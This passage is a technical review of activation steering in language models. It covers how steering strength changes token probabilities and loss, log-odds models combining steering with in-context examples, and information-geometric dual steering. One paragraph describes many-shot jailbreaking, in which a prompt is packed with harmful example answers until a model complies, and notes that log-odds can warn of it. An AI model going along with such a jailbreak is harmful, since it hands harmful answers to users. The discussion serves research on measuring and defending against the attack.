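This is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. The probability of most tokens then rises and falls as in the example. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower steering strength than those inside it, because the rising average passes their lower $M$ first. A token's probability can also peak at a negative strength, and positive steering then only lowers it.

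The total probability of the target concept keeps rising with steering strength, even though the probabilities of most of its tokens eventually fall. This is because the concept's log-odds against everything else change at a rate equal to the average $M$ inside the concept minus the average outside, which is always positive. The total follows an S-shaped curve, which is an exact logistic function of the strength only if $M$ has a single value inside the concept and a single value outside. At very high strengths, the token with the largest $M$ takes nearly all the probability, so the output stays on topic but becomes repetitive. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that the best range is below that, where the concept is likely and several of its tokens still share the probability.

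### The effect on the loss

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For a single context, if the unsteered model's probabilities are correct, the expected loss rises by

$$\log\sum_k p_k(0)\,e^{aM(k)} - a\,\bar M(0) \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(M)\,a^2 ,$$

where the approximation holds for small $a$ and the variance is that of $M$ under the unsteered probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the average over all contexts. In the three-token example the variance is 0.118. At $a=0.1$ the loss rises by 0.00061, close to the approximation's 0.00059, but at $a=4$ it rises by 3.13 and the approximation gives only 0.94.

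Weak steering therefore adds little loss relative to how far it shifts the logits. Halving the strength halves the shift but cuts the added loss to about a quarter. Steering is certain to make the model worse overall only if its predictions were perfect to begin with. A real model makes systematic errors, and weak steering might happen to correct one of them, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily makes the model worse doesn't hold in general.

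In the simplified model, the loss grows in proportion to the strength once the strength is large, but in a transformer the final normalisation prevents this. If we add $a\,v$ at an earlier layer, it passes through the residual stream, while the later layers' outputs change only by a bounded amount because those layers normalise their inputs. As $a$ grows, $a\,v$ comes to dominate the last residual vector. The final normalisation removes that vector's length, so the logits approach those of $v$ alone, whatever the prompt, and the loss levels off.

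The same mechanism makes the logits respond nonlinearly well before that limit. Suppose the last residual vector has length 10, and the steering vector has length 1 and is at right angles to it. With RMSNorm, the steering vector's contribution to any logit is proportional to

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{100 + a^2}} .$$

At strengths of 1, 5, 10 and 20, the contribution reaches 10%, 45%, 71% and 89% of its limit. It therefore grows nearly linearly while the added vector is short compared with the activation, and flattens when the two are about the same length.

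### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each concept, they averaged activations over 500 texts that another model had written to express it. In the main experiments, they then subtracted the average over 500 texts that the steered model had generated when given an empty prompt.

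They followed the probabilities of the eight individual tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200. Most of these rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. This is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because probabilities sum to 1, so if a few tokens end up with nearly all the probability, any others that rose earlier have to fall. The theory makes a more specific prediction, that the tokens with the largest $M$ are the ones that end up most likely. This held for steering at the last layer but generally failed at intermediate layers, which suggests that the later layers change the effect of the vector before it reaches the logits.

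As predicted, every model's loss on a million tokens of web text formed a U around zero steering strength and leveled off at large strengths in both directions.

The S-shaped curve for whole concepts was less reliable. To estimate a concept's probability, the researchers sampled 32 continuations for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked another model whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false". It failed more often for early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. In some cases a punctuation mark became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated.

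At least one failure came from the measurement. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a curve that rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from texts with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judging model had counted as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction removed most of that rise.

The choice of judge may also explain why *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a differently shaped curve. In that study, expression of a trait peaked at moderate strengths and then declined, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell steadily. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word related to the concept, even in a text that made no sense, so a model that repeated "terror" endlessly would still count as expressing evil.

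Sampling can also miss a response to steering. If steering raises the chance that a text shows the concept from 0.001% to 0.1%, the odds grow a hundredfold, but a sample of 384 texts will most likely contain no example in either case.

### Steering and examples as shifts in log-odds

A prompt can change a model's behaviour as well. If it contains many questions answered in the manner of a certain character, the model tends to answer the next question the same way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed that examples and steering both shift the log-odds of the behaviour, and that the shifts add:

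$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + k\,a + \gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the character, $b$ is its log-odds without examples or steering, $a$ is the steering strength and $N$ is the number of examples. The constants $k$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted. If examples were independent evidence, each would add the same amount to the log-odds, and $\alpha$ would be 0. A positive $\alpha$ means later examples add less, in line with earlier measurements of how models learn from long prompts.

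With the invented values $b=-6$, $k=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the probabilities are:

| Examples in the prompt | $a=0$ | $a=1$ | $a=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| 36 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| 64 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.998 |

Every step to the right or down adds 2 to the log-odds, but the gain in probability ranges from 0.016 to 0.38. The behaviour becomes the likelier one when the log-odds cross zero, at

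$$N^* = \left(-\frac{k\,a+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

examples. Here $N^*$ falls from 36 without steering to 16 at $a=1$ and 4 at $a=2$.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five characters, including a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They gave the model up to 128 examples of answers in character, then asked it whether a given statement was something it would say. They fitted the constants to average probabilities and predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and observed values averaged 0.98 for the probabilities and was 0.97 for the crossover points. The overall correlation was 0.97 or 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B.

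The linearity of the last layer doesn't explain this additivity. Half of the statements called for "Yes" and half for "No", so a vector that directly raised the logit of "Yes" would have helped on one half and hurt on the other. The later layers must have combined the steering with the content of each statement, but the result was still close to a constant shift in the average log-odds.

However, the correlations are a lenient test of the equation's exact form because Bigelow and colleagues calculated them on probabilities, where saturation makes large errors in log-odds look small. Predicting log-odds of 6 when the true value is 9 changes the probability by only 0.002. They also interpret the steering term as a change in the model's prior belief and the examples as evidence. The equation is consistent with that interpretation, but any intervention that adds a constant to the log-odds would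 fit the equation equally well.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

If the equation is right, a model's behaviour can change suddenly without any sudden change inside it. In the table, the first four examples raise the unsteered probability from 0.002 to only 0.018. A tester might dismiss that increase, but the log-odds have already moved a third of the way to zero, where the crossover occurs. If a program always picks the more likely answer, its output stays the same until the log-odds cross zero, then switches to the other answer.

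This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of harmful answers until the model starts to give them too. Measuring only how often the model gives a harmful answer may provide no warning, while the log-odds would show how fast the model is approaching the crossover. Some internal changes are abrupt, like the switch between two countries that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues saw in Sonnet 4.5's activations. A steep probability curve can come from either a gradual or an abrupt internal change, and telling them apart requires checking whether the log-odds or the activations jump as well.

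### Where the log-odds stop being linear

Bigelow and colleagues found the S-shaped response only at steering strengths from −3 to 3 for three of the characters and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of an answer in character moved towards 0.5, even after long prompts that had made such answers almost certain. The log-odds therefore returned towards zero, which is inconsistent with a linear response. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model represents the belief linearly only in part of its activation space.

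The normalisation limit is another possible explanation. If strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt, the model gives "Yes" the same probability for every statement. Since "Yes" is in character for half the statements and "No" for the other half, the average probability of the in-character answer is then 0.5, whatever the probability of "Yes".

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the response in log-odds. For each prompt they took two matching answers, one expressing the target concept and one expressing its opposite, and calculated the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. They steered layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct towards psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. The log-odds typically rose in a straight line at small strengths, then bent and levelled off. Small changes to the model's weights,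 scaled up in the same way, produced similar curves.

When each answer is a single token, the output softmax can't cause this flattening, because its log-normaliser cancels in the ratio. For longer answers, some of the curvature may come from the softmax. Once the two answers diverge, the model predicts their remaining tokens from different texts, so the log-normalisers no longer cancel.

Xu and colleagues attribute the flattening to activations leaving the region where the model normally operates, so that later layers can't process them properly. They fitted the curve

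$$(k\,a+\beta)\,D(a)+b,\qquad D(a)=\left(1+\frac{(a-a_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-q},$$

in which $D$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the strength moves away from $a_0$. The fits usually had an $R^2$ above 0.95. But $a_0$, $L$ and $q$ take separate values for positive and negative strengths, which gives nine adjustable constants, and almost any smooth curve of this kind would fit well. The flattening itself is solid evidence of a nonlinear response. The fits don't show whether it comes from unusual activations, the final normalisation or both.

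Xu and colleagues also tracked the total probability of the two answers, as a measure of whether the model still produced sensible text. The log-odds of this total peaked near zero steering strength, fell in both directions and then levelled off, much like the loss curves of Taimeskhanov and colleagues turned upside down.

The same coefficient can also have different effects at different layers. In a model with 2 billion parameters, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that steering broke down at layer 24, where a given coefficient shifted the activations about 2.5 times as far as at layer 22. The paper attributes the breakdown to this larger shift. However, the activations were longer by the same factor, so the shift was no larger relative to them. Layer 24's closeness to the output may matter more.

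### Prompts that respond in opposite directions

A single vector can also affect different prompts differently. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 towards 36 behaviours, using multiple-choice questions. One behaviour was impatience, with the model choosing between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. For many behaviours, steering had the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some prompts. Saturation can't explain these failures, because Braun measured the change in the logit difference between the two answers.

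Each steering vector was the average of 250 activation differences, one per training question. About 150 were enough to fix its direction for most behaviours, so too little data was probably not the cause of unreliable steering. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector.

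Braun concludes that the model often represents these behaviours in a nonlinear way that one direction can't capture. The results show that one direction isn't enough, but not that the response to strength is curved. Suppose that three quarters of prompts respond to steering along $(1,0)$ and the rest respond to steering along $(-1,1)$. The average direction is $(0.5, 0.25)$. Adding this vector to the activations once changes the logit difference by 0.5 for the first group and by −0.25 for the second. The logit difference then changes linearly with steering strength for every prompt, but in the wrong direction for a quarter of them. The map from activations to logits is nonlinear across prompts here because its slope differs between the two groups.

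### Curved steering paths

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curveball Steering* that steering should follow the shape of the activations instead of a straight line. To measure that shape, they trained networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. For pairs of activations, they then compared the length of the shortest route through the space the networks had learned with the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates. They expected a ratio near 1 for a flat space. For four concepts, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking, many pairs had much higher ratios.

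This is weak evidence of curvature. As defined, the ratio also depends on the scale of the compressed coordinates. If reconstruction multiplied every coordinate by 3, the ratio would be 3 everywhere even though the space would be flat. The method also lengthens routes through regions where the trained networks disagree, which raises the ratio.

Raval and colleagues steer an activation by mapping it to a small set of curved coordinates, using polynomials of degree 2 or 3. They move it in a straight line in those coordinates, map it back, and restore whatever the coordinates left out. On artificial data arranged on spheres, the method's advantage over linear steering grew with the curvature. At high curvature, its steered points strayed about a third as far from the surface as those from linear steering. They report that the method also worked better than linear steering in Llama-3.2-1B and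 Phi-3.5-mini, for safety-related behaviours and emotional tone.

A better path through activation space is useful in practice, but it doesn't reveal how the logits change along the straight one. That would require measuring the logit difference at many strengths, prompt by prompt. (Dual steering, which the next section covers, changes the path for a different reason, the geometry of the softmax itself.)

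## The geometry of softmax distributions

The straight-line distance between two activations, which researchers often use to measure how different they are, is a poor guide to how much the model's output differs. Suppose a model has two tokens, and its normalised activation $x$ is a single number equal to their logit difference. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 covers the same distance as moving it from 4 to 6. But because the softmax saturates, the KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one is 0.434 for the first move and only 0.020 for the second.

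In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues argue that two activations should count as close when they produce similar outputs. They use information geometry, which studies distances and straight lines in families of probability distributions. For a softmax layer, the log-normaliser determines both the distances and the straight lines.

### KL divergence as a gap

Write the log-normaliser as a function of the normalised activation:

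$$F(x) = \log\sum_y e^{u_y\cdot x}$$

Its gradient is the mean of the unembedding rows, weighted by the current probabilities:

$$\varphi(x) = \nabla F(x) = \sum_y p_y\,u_y .$$

Now compare the predictions at two activations, $x$ and $x'$. For each token, the log-probability at $x$ minus the log-probability at $x'$ is $u_y\cdot(x-x') + F(x') - F(x)$. Averaging this over the tokens, with their probabilities at $x$, gives the KL divergence:

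$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_x\,\|\,P_{x'}) = F(x') - \big[F(x) + \varphi(x)\cdot(x'-x)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the tangent to $F$ at $x$, evaluated at $x'$. Since $F$ is convex, it never drops below its tangents, and the KL divergence is the gap between $F$ and this tangent at $x'$. In the two-token example, $F(x) = \log(1+e^x)$. The tangent at 0 reaches 1.693 at $x=2$, where $F$ is 2.127, so the gap is 0.434. Between 4 and 6, $F$ is almost a straight line, so the gap is tiny. Going from 2 back to 0 uses a different tangent and gives 0.328, so KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions.

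For a small change $\delta$, the gap depends only on the curvature of $F$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,\qquad H(x) = \sum_y p_y\,(u_y-\varphi)(u_y-\varphi)^\top .$$

The matrix $H$ is the covariance of the unembedding rows under the current prediction, also called the Fisher information. A small change in the activation therefore affects the prediction only to the extent that it shifts the logits of plausible tokens by different amounts. The loss from weak steering in the previous section, $\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(M)\,a^2$, is the same formula along one direction. Because $H$ changes with the prediction, no fixed rescaling of the axes can make straight-line distance measure how much the prediction changes.

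### Two straight lines between predictions

The gradient $\varphi(x)$, which Park and colleagues call the dual coordinate of $x$, can serve as a second set of coordinates. Unless some direction leaves all logit differences unchanged, each activation has its own dual coordinate, so $x$ and $\varphi(x)$ describe the same prediction. But a straight line in one set of coordinates is usually curved in the other.

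Suppose a model with three tokens makes these predictions after two texts:

| | Paris | Berlin | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Second text | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Midpoint of the activations | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Midpoint of the dual coordinates | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.29 |

Taking the midpoint of two activations averages their logits, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities and renormalising. The midpoint of their dual coordinates here corresponds to the mixture, which is the ordinary average of the probabilities.

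Park and colleagues interpret the activation midpoint as AND and the dual midpoint as OR. For original predictions $P_0$ and $P_1$, the activation midpoint is the prediction $P$ that minimises the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_1)$. This average is large if $P$ gives high probability to a token that is unlikely under either original prediction, so the midpoint keeps tokens that are plausible under both. The dual midpoint instead minimises the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,P)$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1\,\|\,P)$. That average is large if $P$ gives low probability to a token that is likely under either original prediction, so the dual midpoint keeps tokens that are likely under at least one.

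An experiment with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images, illustrates this. Given a caption, a softmax over a collection of images assigns each one a probability, and the image vectors play the role of unembedding rows. The midpoint between the activations for "a black dog" and "a white dog" gave a picture of a black-and-white dog a much higher probability than either caption did. The dual midpoint divided the probability more evenly among the images that fit one caption or the other.

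The AND applies to outputs rather than meanings. In the table, the probability of "the" more than doubles because the word can plausibly follow both texts, though it has nothing to do with what Paris and Berlin have in common.

The OR is also less exact than Park and colleagues suggest when they equate the dual midpoint with a mixture. Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional unembeddings −1, 0 and 1. Activations of −3 and 3 give probabilities of (0.950, 0.047, 0.002) and (0.002, 0.047, 0.950). Their equal mixture is (0.476, 0.047, 0.476), but no activation can produce it. Both midpoints are $x=0$, where every token has a probability of one third. In general, the dual midpoint has the same mean unembedding as the mixture, but when there are more tokens than dimensions, it can have different probabilities because of the softmax bottleneck.

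### Why a probe is not an activation

The difference between the two coordinates matters for steering. Suppose a linear probe on the activation $x$ gives the probability that the next word is feminine as $\sigma(\beta\cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of $\beta$ to $x$. Park and colleagues object that $x$ is a point, while the probe is a different kind of object, a function from points to numbers.

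The change of units from the discussion of concept directions doubles the second entry of every activation and halves that of every unembedding row. A probe $\beta = (1, 1)$ must then become $(1, 0.5)$ to give the same readings. Adding $(1, 0.5)$ in the new units moves the original second entry by only 0.25, whereas adding $(1, 1)$ in the old units moved it by 1. Adding the probe to the activation would therefore have different effects in two models with identical behaviour. The dual coordinate avoids this problem because it is an average of unembedding rows, so its second entry halves along with the probe's.

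Dual steering adds the probe to the dual coordinate instead:

$$\varphi(x_t) = \varphi(x_0) + t\,\beta .$$

Consider a model with the unembeddings $(-1,1)$ for "father", $(1,1)$ for "mother" and $(0,0)$ for "friend". The log-odds of "mother" against "father" are $2x_1$, so the probe is $\beta = (2,0)$. Both methods start from the same prediction and steer until "mother" and "father" are equally likely:

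| | father | mother | friend | Dual coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 | (−0.78, 0.80) |
| Ordinary steering | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.529 | (0, 0.47) |
| Dual steering | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0, 0.80) |

Ordinary steering raises the logit of "mother" by 2.18, lowers the logit of "father" by 2.18 and leaves the logit of "friend" at zero. Yet the probability of "friend" more than doubles, because "father" loses much more probability than "mother" gains. Dual steering also raises the second entry of the activation, which keeps the probability of "friend" at 0.20.

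For this reason, Park and colleagues object to judging steering by logit differences, as three of the four had done in their 2023 work on word pairs. A logit difference can stay constant while both probabilities change a lot. The objection matters for predicting what a steered model will write, but not for identifying what each component did.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Suppose we want to set the probe's reading $\beta\cdot x$ to $c$ while changing the prediction as little as possible, measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{x_0}\,\|\,P_x)$. By the gap formula, the gradient of this divergence with respect to $x$ is $\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_0)$. At the minimum, the gradient can't have a component along any direction that keeps $\beta\cdot x$ fixed, so it must be a multiple of $\beta$. The solution, if one exists, is therefore a dual steering step.

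That result minimises the total change, including the intended one. To show that dual steering also minimises the unintended change, Park and colleagues divide the vocabulary into pairs, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens, such as "friend". They need two more assumptions. The probe's reading must completely determine the probability of the concept. And the odds within a pair must be the same for every pair, so that if "mother" is nine times as probable as "father", "aunt" is nine times as probable as "uncle". The total divergence then splits in two:

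$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{x_0}\,\|\,P_x) = m_0\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{concept}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{off-target}).$$

Here $m_0$ is the total probability of the pairs before steering. The off-target distribution treats each pair as a single outcome. Fixing the probe's reading fixes the first term, so minimising the total minimises the second term.

If the divergence is taken in the opposite order, the same split has the total probability of the pairs *after* steering in place of $m_0$. Minimising this reversed divergence favours moving probability away from the pairs, because that shrinks the first term. The ordinary steering step in the example minimises the reversed divergence among all predictions with even odds, and it does so partly by moving a third of the probability to "friend".

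The assumption of equal odds is stricter than the linear representation hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the difference vectors of word pairs can vary in length, so the odds of "queen" over "king" can differ from the odds of "woman" over "man".

### Steering in small steps

Dual steering can't go on indefinitely, because a dual coordinate is an average of unembedding rows and must stay inside their convex hull. In the three-token example, the first entry can't exceed 0.8 while the second stays at 0.8.

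Park and colleagues therefore follow the path in small steps. A small change $\Delta x$ moves the dual coordinate by about $H\Delta x$, so each step must satisfy $H\Delta x = \varepsilon\beta$. The steering vector derived from the causal inner product also multiplies a concept direction by an inverse covariance, but that covariance is fixed and weights every token equally. $H$ weights each token by its current probability, so it changes with each step.

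A further difficulty arises when the model is confident. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains almost no variation between masculine and feminine words, and the equation may have no usable solution. Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix and solve

$$(H + \alpha I)\,v = \beta,$$

then move a fixed distance along $v$. At first, this spreads the probability over more tokens, which brings feminine words into play and makes the next steps more accurate. If $\alpha$ is very large, $v$ points along $\beta$ and the method becomes ordinary steering. They used $\alpha = 0.005$, so their experiments follow the theorem's path only approximately.

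### Tests on text and images

The tests on text ran Gemma-3-4B, an open language model from Google, on passages from the web. The concepts were three changes of verb form (such as "maintain" to "maintains") and a change from English to French. For MetaCLIP-2, the concepts included changes of colour in generated pictures of simple shapes, and changes from dog to cat or carrot to broccoli in photographs. The researchers built each probe from the difference between two averages, either of activations or of dual coordinates.

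They compared the methods at equal probabilities of the target concept, using three measures of unintended change:

- the total probability of the pairs, which should stay constant;
- the KL divergence of the off-target distribution from its starting point;
- the change in each outcome's reciprocal rank, weighted by its original probability, so that a fall from first to second place counts as 0.5 and a fall from tenth to twentieth as 0.05.

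Dual steering generally did better on all three. After "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Partway through, ordinary steering gave "to" a substantial share of the probability. For the caption "a photo of one cat", ordinary steering from cat to dog made a picture of both animals together the most likely image at intermediate strengths.

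Ordinary steering sometimes preserved the off-target distribution just as well, as measured by KL divergence. This happened when the total probability of the pairs stayed roughly constant anyway, for example because the pairs started with nearly all the probability and the steering vector favoured them over neutral tokens. It was common when the vector was the difference between average activations, which is the kind most researchers use. The practical advantage may therefore be smaller than the most striking examples suggest, although ordinary steering could still reorder the off-target outcomes.

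The probes also violated the theorem's assumption that a probe's reading fully determines the concept's probability. Along the dual steering paths, the concept was usually less probable than in natural texts with the same reading. The evidence that dual steering works in these models comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

### Carrying the metric back to earlier layers

All of this applies to the vector that the unembedding multiplies, while most steering takes place many layers earlier. Two papers from 2026 extend the local metric to those layers. Let $h$ be an activation at an earlier layer, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the final activation $x$ with respect to $h$ for one particular text. A small change $\delta$ in $h$ changes $x$ by about $J\delta$, so

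$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta,\qquad G = J^\top H J .$$

Raval and colleagues fitted curved coordinates that describe which activations tend to occur. The matrix $G$ instead describes how activations affect the prediction, and it does not have to be fitted.

To change the probe's reading by $\rho$ at the lowest cost, write $q = J^\top\beta$ for the direction in which the reading rises fastest. If $G$ is invertible, the cheapest change is

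$$\delta = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{-1} q}\,G^{-1}q ,$$

which at the last layer is a small step of dual steering. Any other change with the same effect on the reading differs from this one by some vector $e$ and costs an extra $\tfrac12 e^\top G e$. The direction of the error matters as well as its length. If $G$ is 1 along one axis and 0.0001 along another, an error of length 1 along the first costs 0.5, but an error of length 10 along the second costs only 0.005. Crude steering vectors may work as well as they do because much of their error lies in directions that hardly affect the output.

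There seem to be many such directions. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed $G$ exactly for GPT-2 Small and measured its effective number of directions, which would be 768 if all of them mattered equally. The median was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, although the approximation for these models could detect at most 50.

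### Tests of FishBack

Wang and colleagues steered these three models towards the same three verb forms that Park and colleagues used. They raised the probability of the new form to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and compared unintended change at each level. The table gives the median ratio of the other method's unintended change to FishBack's, with the share of cases in which FishBack caused less unintended change in brackets. For the two larger models, it covers only the early and middle layers.

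| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| The same procedure without the metric | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| The best of five existing methods in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

The last row is a demanding comparison because nobody could know in advance which method would do best in a given case. The middle row is the best evidence that the metric itself helps.

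However, the measure of unintended change does not capture the problem that Park and colleagues emphasise most. It compares only the probabilities of the neutral tokens before and after steering, rescaled each time to sum to 1. In the example with "father", "mother" and "friend", it would be zero for ordinary steering, because "friend" is the only neutral token. Wang and colleagues justify the measure by saying that the verb pairs have only a small share of the probability in their test contexts. But they selected contexts in which the three most likely tokens all belonged to these pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7.

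The tested method also differs slightly from the derived one. The exact formula could require impractically large steps, so the tested method fixes how much of each step goes along $q$ and uses the formula only for the rest. The comparisons leave out cases where either method missed its target. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached about 70% of the targets, and the version without the metric reached 23% to 36%.

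The advantage mostly disappeared about three quarters of the way through the two 8-billion-parameter models, where only 3 of 36 comparisons were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to $G$ becoming more uniform, which leaves less to correct, but their measurements fit this explanation poorly. In Llama-3-8B, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue in the approximation was about 4,000 at layer 16 and 3,900 at layer 24, yet the number of significant comparisons fell from 10 of 18 to 1 of 18. In GPT-2 Small, the advantage became more consistent in later layers, although $G$ was more uniform there.

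### Predicting the cost of an intervention

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) tested the formula for $G$ more broadly, using small changes at three depths in 11 models. The ratio of actual to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Any smooth network must satisfy the formula for small enough changes, so this result mainly confirms that the calculation is correct and the changes were small enough.

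A more informative test used $G$ to predict the ratio of the disturbance ordinary steering causes in the output to the disturbance caused by corrected steering with the same effect. Across 3,515 measurements, the actual ratio was typically 97% of the predicted one. The prediction was less accurate for stronger interventions, with the actual ratio averaging 92%, 86% and 76% of the predicted one at the three strengths tested.

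When Picozzi recomputed the directions after every step, the ordinary paths accumulated 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence as the corrected ones. These ratios are much larger than FishBack's, but the two papers measure different things. Picozzi added up the divergences between successive outputs and changed the log-odds by at most 0.4, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. The stronger FishBack tests raised a probability from 0.05 to 0.90, which changes the log-odds by 5.1. A method based on derivatives should have its greatest advantage when the changes are small.

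Straight-line distance is sometimes a reasonable guide to how much the output changes. In 303 trials, Picozzi removed a single sparse autoencoder feature from Pythia-410M. The KL divergence predicted by $G$ had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual KL divergence, while the feature's activation alone reached 0.896.

Picozzi's claim that models share a geometry concerns their outputs. For every pair among 200 pieces of text, Picozzi measured how far apart a model's two predictions were, using

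$$d = 2\arccos\sum_y\sqrt{p_y\,p'_y} .$$

The Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions is the length of the shortest path between them, using the Fisher information to measure each small step. The Paris and Berlin predictions are 2.19 apart, and the maximum is $\pi$. These distances ranked pairs similarly across ten models with different architectures and training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. This similarity is expected because all the models learned to predict similar text, and it doesn't show that they compute their outputs in the same way.

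At earlier layers, $G$ as used in both papers is also limited because it measures only the effect on the next token. Through attention, an activation can also affect much later tokens, so a direction that has little effect by this measure may still matter. One of Picozzi's experiments partly addresses this. Picozzi learned a single steering vector from four prompts, using a metric averaged over four reference prompts, and applied it to eight new prompts. The average effect on the new prompts was in the intended direction in all 24 settings. Over whole continuations of the reference prompts, the vector caused about 3 to 6 times less KL divergence than ordinary steering.

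But those continuations came from the same four prompts that determined the metric, so the experiment doesn't show how well the vector preserves behaviour on other text. Picozzi also matched the methods by their effect on the prompts used for learning, not on the new prompts. The paper has a single author, the models in this experiment had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the code is available only on request. The results are promising, but they need independent replication on larger models.
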